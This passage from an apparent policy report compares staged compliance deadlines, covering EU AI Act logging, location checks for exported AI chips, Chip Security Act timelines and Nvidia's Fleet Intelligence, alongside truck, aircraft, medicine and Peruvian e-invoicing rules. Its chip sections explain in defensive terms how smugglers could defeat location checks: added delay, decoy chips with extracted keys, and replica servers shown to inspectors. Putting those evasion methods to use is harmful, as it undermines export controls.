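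The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for its proposal, saying it had no policy options it could meaningfully compare. But lawmakers had at least one option for logging, which was to keep the August 2026 date for basic logs, with a period of soft enforcement, and postpone the duties that depended on assessors and detailed standards. Without working supervisors, few officials would have inspected those logs, and firms could have deleted many of them after six months. Even so, employers could have used them to find faults, and rejected applicants would have had a better chance of proving what happened.

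## Location checks for exported AI chips

AI chips can be shipped to another country, whereas event logs usually stay with the software that writes them. US export controls bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, but exporters can sell them in many other places, where a buyer may resell them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, cites press reports that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled chips.

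An export licence names the buyer and the country, but the chipmaker often loses track of a chip after the first sale. Customers may buy from Nvidia, from server builders such as Dell, or from small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips. A location record would make it harder for these companies to claim they did not know. Avellar and Grunewald also describe the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. They doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough, so they prefer checks that private companies can help run.

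### How a timed message limits the distance

In the most widely discussed check, a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because light travels about 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to go there and back. In optical fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of its full speed, which reduces the limit to roughly 1,000 km. Cables also take detours, and equipment along the route adds delay, so the chip is probably even closer. A cautious verifier would still use 1,500 km, because a radio link through the air carries signals at almost the full speed of light.

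| Round trip | Limit at full light speed | Limit in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 3 milliseconds | 450 km | 300 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose a server in Singapore checks the location of a chip licensed for Malaysia. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not on the mainland. A server in Hanoi would need a reply in under a millisecond, because Hanoi is less than 150 km from China.

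Several servers can narrow the area further, because the chip must lie within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine the delays to trace this region. The precision depends heavily on where the servers are. In tests for *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), the method located one chip to within 79 km where servers were dense, but another only to within 298 km because the nearest trusted server was farther away.

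According to the same paper, a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because whoever controls the machine can add delay. Slow replies from an honest customer with a poor internet connection can therefore look the same as a smuggler's.

Smugglers can also disconnect the chip. Radar can still detect a ship that turns off its AIS transmitter, but there is no comparable way to detect a disconnected chip. Losing contact with a chip therefore has to count as a warning, even though this also happens when a data centre loses power or a technician removes a faulty server. A workable rule needs to specify how long a chip can be out of contact before somebody has to explain why.

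### Proving which chip replied

A smuggler could leave a cheap decoy in Malaysia to answer the location checks while the real chip is used in China. To prevent this, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design this feature to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. With laboratory equipment, such a person could extract the key and copy it to a decoy.

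They propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. The verifier records the results before sale and later asks the chip to repeat the race with a particular starting number, which stops a cheat from replaying an old answer. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, the method identified the chip correctly 98.8% of the time from one run and every time from two.

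Twenty-four chips is a very small sample compared with the number in use, and Tee and Happel say they still need to test whether the fingerprints survive transport and changes in temperature. Each run also took about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of even 1%, or 29 milliseconds, could hide a move of more than 4,000 km. Fingerprinting is a promising way to prove a chip's identity, but proving its location too would require a program that runs faster or with very steady timing.

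### Inspections and other checks

Avellar and Grunewald rate timed messages as highly effective and not invasive, and think the US could introduce them in about a year. They give on-site inspections the same rating for effectiveness but call them invasive and costly. Video inspections get a medium rating because a company can stage them, and checks of shipping documents get a low one because people can forge the documents. Nobody has yet used timed messages to enforce export controls, so their high rating is a forecast.

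Inspectors can also be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had displayed non-working replicas, with makers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers they had already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works. A timed message would have exposed the replicas because they could not reply, but it provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The two methods therefore work better together, with messages used for routine checks and visits when something looks wrong.

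Neither method shows who is using a chip. A Chinese developer can rent computing power in a Malaysian data centre without moving any equipment. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on that loophole on 16 November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### From 180 days to one year

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. The original bill would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of enactment (PolicyRisk, a bill-summary site). By July, a redrafted version had extended the deadline to one year (House Rules Committee, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In August, Huizenga tried to add the measure to that year's defence bill, again with a one-year deadline (House Rules Committee, 2025). That attempt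 failed, but on 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*).

In June 2026 Huizenga offered a longer text for the next defence bill. The table compares its stages with those of the 2025 bill and shows when each would fall if the president signed the law on 31 December 2026. The dates for the June text come from Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

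| Stage | 2025 bill | June 2026 text | Example date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the mechanisms Commerce plans to require | None | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Draft rules | No date | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and start of the duty | 180 days | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms | Required within two years of the review if Commerce found them appropriate | Allowed within two years of the review | By 31 December 2030 |

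Three annual reviews follow the first, so on this schedule Commerce could still order a stronger mechanism in late 2033. The change from "shall" to "may" in the last stage matters more than the longer deadlines. The 2025 bill would have made Commerce require any stronger mechanism it found appropriate, but the June text lets it find one appropriate without requiring it.

The staged deadlines apply more to Commerce than to exporters. Commerce would have only 95 days to collect comments on its draft and publish the final rule, and exporters' duty would start no later than the deadline for that rule. If Commerce used all the time allowed, exporters would have to prepare from the draft. Truckers, by contrast, had two years to fit their recorders. Software checks take less time to install, but exporters would still have no time to adjust to a late change in the final rule.

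The June text sets no size threshold, so a small reseller that exports chips would have the same deadline as Nvidia. But Commerce can choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and could be stricter where it expects more smuggling.

### What the June text leaves out

An exporter might comply without any timed messages, because the June text defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly. Commerce could accept periodic inventories at the customer's site, or confirmations from a US-based company that it still controls all its chips. It could also approve any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips to a country under a US arms embargo or another country that Commerce names.

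The text also specifies that nothing in it directs Commerce to require physical changes to hardware, or mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a remote kill switch. The June text drops the 2025 bill's requirement that Commerce study ways to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips. These clauses limit what Congress orders but do not stop Commerce from acting under its other powers. A separate timing clause requires the first mechanisms to use techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. That should spare exporters from having to depend on unfinished technology, as EU hauliers did with their tachographs. Newer techniques would have to wait for the later reviews, and any that needed new hardware would take longer still.

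The duty applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It does not apply to chips in the United States. Chips already abroad, including those exported in the year before the duty starts, are exempt unless they change hands or move to another country. A smuggler who moves one of these exempt chips to China would break the law, but without a mechanism on the chip, nobody would receive an alert. Commerce could narrow this gap by using a separate power in the text to verify where exported chips are and keep a record of them, but it would not have to.

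Commerce could also waive any of the requirements, but only if it found that the mechanisms put an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export-control powers had not dealt with problems caused by large numbers of foreign chips outside the rule. It would then have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before using the waiver. The July 2025 draft asked for only seven days' notice.

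Some critics want a stricter law. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that the inspections are only "periodic" and that a company with advance notice can move incriminating equipment. The allegations about replica servers support that concern. Rehman also argues that the deadlines are too long given how fast AI is developing, but notes that they are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

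### The defence bill in December 2026

Supporters tried to pass the Act by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for about half a century. In August 2026, three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, asked House leaders to include it along with two other bills, which would restrict sales to China of advanced chips and of the machines that make them. American Compass said all three bills were reportedly already in an amendment to the Senate's version. Semafor reported at the time that the White House opposed them.

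Support grew in November. By then, Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, then supported adding chip restrictions to the bill.

Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first signalled his support for the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Eastland reported in Bloomberg that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and that people familiar with the talks said they had changed little.

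Negotiators had not released the final text at that point, and neither chamber had voted on the package. If the changes were as small as those people said, the stages are probably still the ones in the June text. Eastland's description of the duty, a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", also fits the June definition. But even a change that looks small in a negotiation, such as from 12 months to 18 or from "may" back to "shall", would matter a great deal to exporters, so the dates are provisional until the text is public.

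### Where the companies and sponsors stand

In *UNANIMOUS*, a release from his office on the committee vote, Bill Huizenga argues that smuggling networks and front companies keep moving US chips into restricted countries despite existing controls. The sponsors also offer exporters a possible benefit, since the June text directs Commerce to consider recommending more flexible export rules for chips that carry a security mechanism. Under such rules, a company that could prove where its chips were might find it easier to sell them in countries such as Malaysia.

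That benefit helps explain why the industry is divided. Some industry groups feared that the Act would hurt sales abroad, but a group of companies rejected this argument in a letter supporting the Act, according to a June 2026 news story, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Resellers also have a practical interest. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the US server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the new rules could slow business with customers who had already passed vetting, and that his company would adopt location software if it helped win approvals.

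Nvidia's best-known objection was to a different kind of control from location checks. In August 2025, it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This security argument is serious but applies little to the June text, which does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's cybersecurity.

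Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That was fair for a check that has to defeat a determined smuggler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tracking by timed messages as highly feasible, but estimates that it would take two to four years and be relatively imprecise. Avellar and Grunewald allow about one year, an estimate that relies on security features Nvidia's chips already have. One year therefore looks realistic for a check on cooperative customers, but too short for one that also resists a laboratory attack on the chip.

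### What Nvidia's software can do

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. Installation had been optional when Nvidia described the software in December 2025, and the company stressed then that its chips had no hardware tracking technology.

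The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends data on temperature, power use, errors and configuration to a free service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the program can read data but cannot change the machine, and it has published the code so that customers can check this. Every day the service also checks cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration.

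The location feature uses the delay in a chip's communication with Nvidia's servers to estimate which country the chip is in, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Customers can use the results when BIS audits them.

Coverage is still limited. Nvidia says the software monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. For comparison, by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers alone, though none had shipped. The cryptographic identity check works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so location estimates for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200, are easier to fake with a decoy.

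Nvidia did not give a start date for the requirement or the exact method for checking location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers that refuse. Nvidia plans to continue visiting customers' sites after delivery, which could catch some who refuse.

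The arrangement also leaves a company that profits from selling the chips in charge of checking them. Self-certification failed to keep bad recorders out of US trucks. Unlike a one-person recorder supplier, Nvidia has a reputation and export licences to protect, but an outside check would still make its results more credible. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditors accredited by BIS, but no such accreditation system exists yet. To have auditors in place when the duty starts, Commerce would have to begin accrediting them before its rule is final, or risk a shortage of approved testers like the one Canada had with truck recorders.

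## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the eight schedules. Each length runs from the adoption of the rule (or, for the audit trail, of the exchanges' plan) to the last main compliance date. "Unknown" means there seems to be no reliable figure.

| Case | What firms record | How the duty was staged | Planned length | Actual length | Extensions | Cost trend | Measured effect |
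|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trucks | Driving time | By type of recorder already fitted | 4 years | 4 years | None | Price estimate fell before the duty began; later trend unknown | Fewer hours violations; small carriers' crashes did not fall |
| US aircraft | Position | One date for all | Nearly 10 years | Nearly 10 years | None | Basic equipment roughly halved in price by 2016, then flat | Unknown |
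| Ships on international voyages | Identity, position, course | By type and size | About 7 years | About 4 years | None; brought forward once | Unknown | Fewer data errors; security effect unclear |
| US medicines | Sale of each package | By detail of record and place in supply chain | 10 years | At least 14 years | At least 6 | Unknown | More complete data; effect on counterfeits unknown |
| US share and options trades | Orders and trades | By firm size and type of record | 3 years | Nearly 8 years | 1, after the builders missed their date | Running cost rose until 2024, then fell | Unknown |
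| US agencies' computers | Security events | By quality of logs | 2 years | Unfinished; new dates run to July 2027 | None; replaced in 2026 | Unknown | Effect on security unknown |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Events in the system | By type of AI | 3 years | 4 years, if the new dates hold | 1 | Unknown | Not yet in force |
| Exported US AI chips | Location | Mainly by steps in rulemaking | 1 year | Not yet law | Draft deadline moved from 180 days to a year | Unknown | Not yet in force |

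These eight cases are not a random sample of staged rules. Each has a published schedule, and most are well documented because people argued over them. Programmes that ran quietly, or that governments dropped early, are probably missing, so the cases cannot show how often staged deadlines slip. They can show what is possible, such as bringing a deadline forward by up to three years, and disprove general claims, such as that ten years' notice is always enough.

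The eight cases are also weak evidence about cause and effect, because no regulator seems to have designed its schedule to measure results. The best study of the eight, on truck recorders, used roadside inspection data that officials collected for other reasons. Better evidence on costs, small firms and last-minute buying comes from other rules.

### Costs and the effect of waiting

Only the aircraft case has a clear record of prices falling before a deadline, and most of the drop came before most owners bought. The audit trail started years late and still cost more than the SEC had forecast.

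*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compares forecasts with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules, most of them American. It counts a forecast as accurate if the outcome was within 25% of it or within the agency's own range of error.

| What the agency forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
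| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Agencies therefore overestimated total cost far more often than they underestimated it. The paper's abstract gives six underestimates, which matches the figure for unit cost. Cheaper technology explains only part of this pattern, because some rules cost less by achieving less. Spending under a 1976 standard for coke ovens was far below the forecast mainly because many firms did not fully comply. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) overestimated unit costs for three rules and underestimated them for four, so it had no clear bias. Forecasts were most consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, which let firms look for the cheapest way to comply. At least seven of those eight rules cost less than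 expected.

Harrington and colleagues also considered whether delay itself lowers costs. Critics accuse an industry of exaggerating when it warns that a rule will be ruinous, wins a postponement and then complies cheaply, but its estimate may have been about right for a rule that took effect at once. For example, firms searched hard for substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals during the two years the US government spent developing its rule. One substitute, which nobody could make commercially in 1986, was in most new American car air conditioners from 1991. But a vehicle-inspection programme ran far past its 1992 deadline and still cost much more than forecast. Delay seems to help when someone is working on a cheaper product during it, and firms have a reason to do that work if they expect the rule to take effect.

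Few cost forecasts have been checked against what the rules actually cost. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) drew on studies of just 13 significant EPA rules. Counting how many forecasts were too high can also mislead. Suppose an agency forecasts $100 million for each of ten rules, and nine cost $90 million while the tenth costs $190 million. The forecasts were right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Some rules also cost much more than expected. Heavy Duty Trucking reported a truck dealers' study which found that EPA's cost estimates for its 2004 to 2010 engine rules were too low by a factor of two to five, and that the rules had made trucks substantially more expensive. The dealers had an interest in that finding, but it is a reason not to assume that forecasts are always too high.

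### Which deadlines held

The deadlines for truck recorders and US aircraft did not change, and governments shortened the schedule for ships. The deadlines for medicines, the audit trail and the EU AI Act moved. OMB never moved the deadlines for its security logs, but most agencies missed them.

The length of notice doesn't explain the difference. Medicine firms had ten years and were not ready, while the smallest ships had about two years after their deadline moved forward. A statutory date is no guarantee either, since Congress set both the two-year period for truck recorders and the ten-year period for medicines.

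A better explanation is whether a firm can comply on its own. A trucker, pilot or shipowner could buy an approved device and have it fitted. Wholesalers needed data from drug makers, brokers needed a database that the exchanges had not finished, and AI providers were waiting for standards. US agencies did not have to wait for one another, but they still missed deadlines because they lacked money and faced no penalty. The regulator's resolve also matters. The EU postponed its deadline for aircraft equipment that American owners were already buying.

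Eight cases are too few to show why some schedules held and others slipped. The three that held all required a physical device on a vehicle or ship, which an inspector can check on the spot, while most of those that slipped involved software records. The three could have held because the equipment was physical or because inspectors could check it on the spot. Location checks on chips may eventually help separate these explanations, because a chip is a physical device but checking its location depends on software and on servers that somebody else runs.

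### Small firms and electronic invoices in Peru

Three of the eight schedules gave smaller operators more time. Governments later withdrew most of the extra time for small ships, the FDA gave small pharmacies even more, and small brokers had to wait for the exchanges' database like everyone else. These cases don't show whether the extra time made compliance cheaper for small operators.

The best evidence on staging by size comes from Peru. An electronic invoice is a bill in a machine-readable format, and in Peru a copy goes automatically to the tax authority. Firms could use these invoices from the mid-2000s, but few did. In 2013 the authority announced it would make them compulsory in waves, starting with the largest firms because they brought in the most revenue and could update their computer systems more easily. Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues studied the results in *Digitalization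 to improve tax compliance* (2022). The table shows the four waves they used up to 2017.

| Firms | Number | Average yearly sales | Original date | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest issuers of invoices | 238 | $400 million | October 2014 | August 2015 |
| Large | 778 | $50 million | July 2015 | January 2016 |
| Large | 520 | $30 million | July 2016 | July 2017 |
| Mostly small and medium | 11,807 | $5 million | December 2016 | January 2018 |

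Two other waves covered about 7,400 firms that the authority had caught in fraudulent transactions. Bellon and colleagues left these waves out because audits and closer monitoring could also have changed how the firms behaved. Tens of thousands of smaller firms followed in 2018.

Only 40% to 60% of firms had switched by the original dates. The authority then allowed about another year on average, and more than 80% eventually switched. Bellon and colleagues call this a good strategy, but no comparable wave went without an extension, so it is unclear how many firms would have switched as quickly if the deadline had been fixed.

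The study used quarterly tax records for about 53,000 firms to compare those that had reached their original deadline with those that had not. The table shows the changes over the first year. "Smaller" means taxable sales below about $3 million a year, and an asterisk marks results that could easily be chance.

| What firms reported or paid | All firms | Smaller firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
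| Taxable sales | +7.4% | +10.6% | +3.8% |
| Taxable purchases | +5.5% | +10.1% | +0.1%* |
| Value-added tax owed | +8.2% | +11.6% | +4.3%* |
| Value-added tax paid | +5.4%* | +19.6% | −10.9% |

The number of employees rose by only 1.6%, so firms had probably been hiding most of the extra sales. Construction, where tax compliance was poor, reported 24% more sales. Across all firms, tax owed rose by an estimated 6.7%, but tax paid fell by 3.1% in the first year. Many firms used tax credits from earlier years to pay less, which is why payments by large firms fell. The authority had also not yet changed its audits to use the new data. In Rwanda, *E-invoicing, tax audits and VAT compliance* (Murasi, Karangwa and Kotsogiannis) found that electronic invoices increased net tax payments overall and made audits more efficient.

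The smaller firms changed most, as with truck recorders, where the biggest carriers already had few violations. Starting with large firms therefore introduces monitoring where it is easiest, but may change behaviour least. It can still help spread the technology. *Digitalization and Tax Compliance Spillovers* (Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2022) found that firms were more likely to adopt electronic invoices voluntarily if their trading partners had to use them.

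A later date did not protect every small firm. More firms than usual stopped reporting sales after the authority announced the requirement, especially in sectors with poor tax compliance, and survival was lowest about a year later, around the deadlines. Some may have feared exposure, and others may have found the new system too expensive, although the authority offered a free online portal. The estimates in the table cover only businesses that reported sales in every quarter, so they leave out the firms that stopped. The study also did not cover very small or unregistered businesses.

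### How a staged rollout lets a regulator measure effects

A staged rollout provides a comparison group while some firms are still waiting to comply. Suppose large firms must install loggers in January and smaller ones a year later. During that year, reported accidents fall by 12% at the large firms and by 5% at the smaller ones. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the rule accounts for the difference of seven percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

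The comparison fails if the two groups were already on different paths. Bellon and colleagues checked the six quarters before each date and generally found no significant difference. They also looked for changes after the announcement, because firms that react early make the effect at the deadline look smaller than it is. Some firms closed after the announcement, but tax owed did not change. Firms with early deadlines may also affect those with later ones, for example by refusing to buy from suppliers without electronic invoices. This matters less in sectors that sell mainly to final consumers, and when Bellon and colleagues looked only at those sectors, tax owed still rose by 13.6%.

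The regulator also needs the same information about firms with the equipment and firms that don't yet have it, so it cannot rely on the logs. Peru had tax returns from every firm in the study, and the truck researchers had inspection reports. For AI, the equivalent might be reports of incidents or complaints from all providers, starting well before the first logging date.

Staging by size makes it harder to compare firms with earlier and later deadlines, because large and small firms often grow at different rates. For a clearer answer, a regulator could assign dates at random within each size group, or compare firms just above and just below the threshold. A single date for everyone, as the FAA set for aircraft, leaves no comparison group.

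### Rushing to buy before the deadline

A rule that exempts existing equipment gives buyers a reason to buy before it takes effect. The best-studied example is EPA's standards for new truck engines of model year 2007, which cut the limit on soot particles by 90% and the limit on nitrogen oxides by slightly more. EPA expected them to add $3,230 to the price of a large truck in the early years and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Industry analysts and manufacturers predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000, and some analysts advised truckers to buy early.

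Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, studied monthly US sales of the heaviest trucks from 1991 to 2015. They predicted each month's sales from oil prices, the size of the economy, the season and the year, and compared the predictions with actual sales. By their dating, the limits took effect in July 2007. Truckers bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than predicted in the seven months before that, and about 5,230 fewer a month in the seven months after. The two figures are close, so firms had probably moved their purchases forward without buying more trucks overall. Simply comparing the two periods would make it look as if the rule had cut sales by nearly 9,700 trucks a month, when most of that difference was a change in timing.

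The published version, *Anticipation and environmental regulation* (2018), estimates a total of 31,164 early purchases, with up to $118 million in environmental damage over the trucks' lifetimes. The extra new trucks also have an offsetting benefit, because they push down freight rates and lead owners to scrap their oldest and dirtiest vehicles sooner. Lam and Bausell (2007) found a similar rush before an earlier engine deadline, with production 20% to 23% higher in the preceding six months.

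Freeman, Robo and colleagues (2022), consultants commissioned by three environmental groups, disagree in *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales*. They compared medium and heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, and found that sales of medium and heavy trucks were 38% above expectations in the second half of 2006. An early rush should have caused a drop in the next six months, but they found no significant one. For the heaviest trucks alone, one of their models does show both the rise and the drop, with sales 45% higher than expected in 2006 and 23% lower in 2007. They suggest that the coming recession caused this drop, because truck sales often fall before the economy does. They also note that earlier estimates of the rush ranged from no trucks to 119,000.

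Part of the disagreement comes from method. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins gave each calendar year its own average, so above-average sales in early 2007 had to be balanced by below-average sales later that year. A steady decline through 2007 for any reason would produce much the same pattern. Sales in early 2007 could also be high for that year but low compared with 2006, which may be why a study for EPA found them below expectations. A recession might explain the later fall in sales, but not the earlier surge. On balance, there probably was a rush to buy the heaviest trucks, mostly in 2006, but its size is very uncertain.

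Freeman and colleagues found no such pattern around the engine rules of 2002, 2010 and 2014, although Lam and Bausell had found one before the 2002 deadline. Buyers may hurry only when they can afford new trucks and have work for them. Some fleets told Heavy Duty Trucking that they had already been buying early ahead of the model year 2027 engine rule, but Truck Parts & Service's *What would tossing GHG regulations do to truck sales?* reported that the weak freight market was preventing a general rush.

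Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in standards or giving credits for early compliance, so that the price does not jump on one day. The 2007 rule had already done this in part. Only half of new engines had to meet the full nitrogen oxide limit until 2010, and manufacturers could average across their engines. But the soot limit applied in full from the start and led manufacturers to add advanced exhaust filters. Phasing in one requirement may do little to prevent a price jump if another costly requirement takes effect all at once.

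There are no comparable figures for the eight cases, but the EU AI Act and the June 2026 text on chips both give companies a reason to sell or export products before the duty starts, because they largely exempt those products. The truck recorder rule limited this incentive by ending its exemption for older devices on a fixed date.

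## Whether staged deadlines can keep pace with AI development

The eight schedules run from one year to at least 14, and AI can change a great deal in even the shortest of them. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported 41.3% for a new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The rise took about 13 months, less than the 16 months by which the EU delayed its logging duty for systems such as hiring tools.

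### How far AI moves during a phase-in

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent would succeed half the time. In January 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reworked METR's analysis in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, so the growth rate looks robust.

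The table applies both doubling times to schedules of different lengths.

| Schedule | Length | Growth in task length if it doubles every 131 days | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on chips, June 2026 text | 1 year | 7 times | 3 times |
| EU delay to the high-risk duties | 16 months | 13 times | 5 times |
| Truck recorders, notice before the first deadline | 2 years | 48 times | 11 times |
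| Audit trail, original plan | 3 years | 330 times | 35 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last three years, so the bottom row only illustrates how fast repeated doubling adds up.

Developers also replace their models every few months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Anthropic's latest gap was no longer than that. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, discussed Opus 5.5 in November 2026, about six weeks after the model's technical documentation came out, and Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.5 by early May 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5.5 among the models not yet measured. At one release every two months, a developer would bring out eight models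 during the EU's 16-month delay.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these tests exaggerate what AI can do at work. OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI show the length of tasks growing much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predict. METR's November results give his argument some support, because AI models designed evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful. The Remote Labor Index is harder to dismiss because its tasks are paid projects, but they are also self-contained and have a clear result. AI is therefore probably improving at well-defined tasks much faster than it is changing ordinary workplaces. This weakens the case for hurrying rules on hiring software more than it does for rules on frontier developers, whose work includes a lot of coding and experiments that a computer can check.

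A record of the time, model version, input and output stays useful however capable the model becomes. Detailed technical standards become outdated faster, and the EU's logging standard will have taken four years even if it arrives on time. A long delay can also do more harm than the simple delay model predicts, because the yearly harm may grow as AI becomes more capable.

### New chips soon outweigh old ones

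Growth helps a rule that covers only new hardware, because old equipment quickly becomes a small part of the total. Suppose the world's AI chips have a combined computing power S on the day a rule starts, and that this doubles every T months. After t months the total is S × 2^(t/T). If nobody retires a chip, the older ones still supply S, so the share supplied by chips installed after the start date is:

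share = 1 − 2^(−t/T)

*Trends in AI* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles every nine months. The stock of chips grows at the same rate if sales keep growing steadily, so nine months is a good current value for T. An older Epoch AI estimate, growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, gives a T of seven months. The last column of the table shows what would happen if growth slowed further.

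| Time since the rule started | T = 7 months (older estimate) | T = 9 months (latest) | T = 12 months (slower growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| 2 years | 91% | 84% | 75% |
| 3 years | 97% | 94% | 88% |

Trucks turn over far more slowly than chips. If a fleet stays the same size and each truck lasts 15 years, new trucks make up only 7% of it after one year and 13% after two. Some trucks last much longer, which is why the recorder exemption for old trucks still mattered in 2026. Exempting existing chips could therefore be tolerable, even though a similar exemption would undermine a truck rule for a decade.

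Growth in new computing power may slow further. It has already fallen from about sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, though they were not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year and might not keep rising quickly after 2026.

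Chips also take time to enter use after they are sold. If the lag is three months, chips sold after the start date supply only 50% of the computing power in use a year later, instead of 60%. An inspector counting chips would also find a lower share of new ones, because each generation is more powerful than the last. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 49% more performance each year, so higher spending accounts for only about 1.7-fold of the 2.5-fold yearly growth. If the price per chip stayed the same, newer chips would make up about 41% of all chips after one year and 65% after two.

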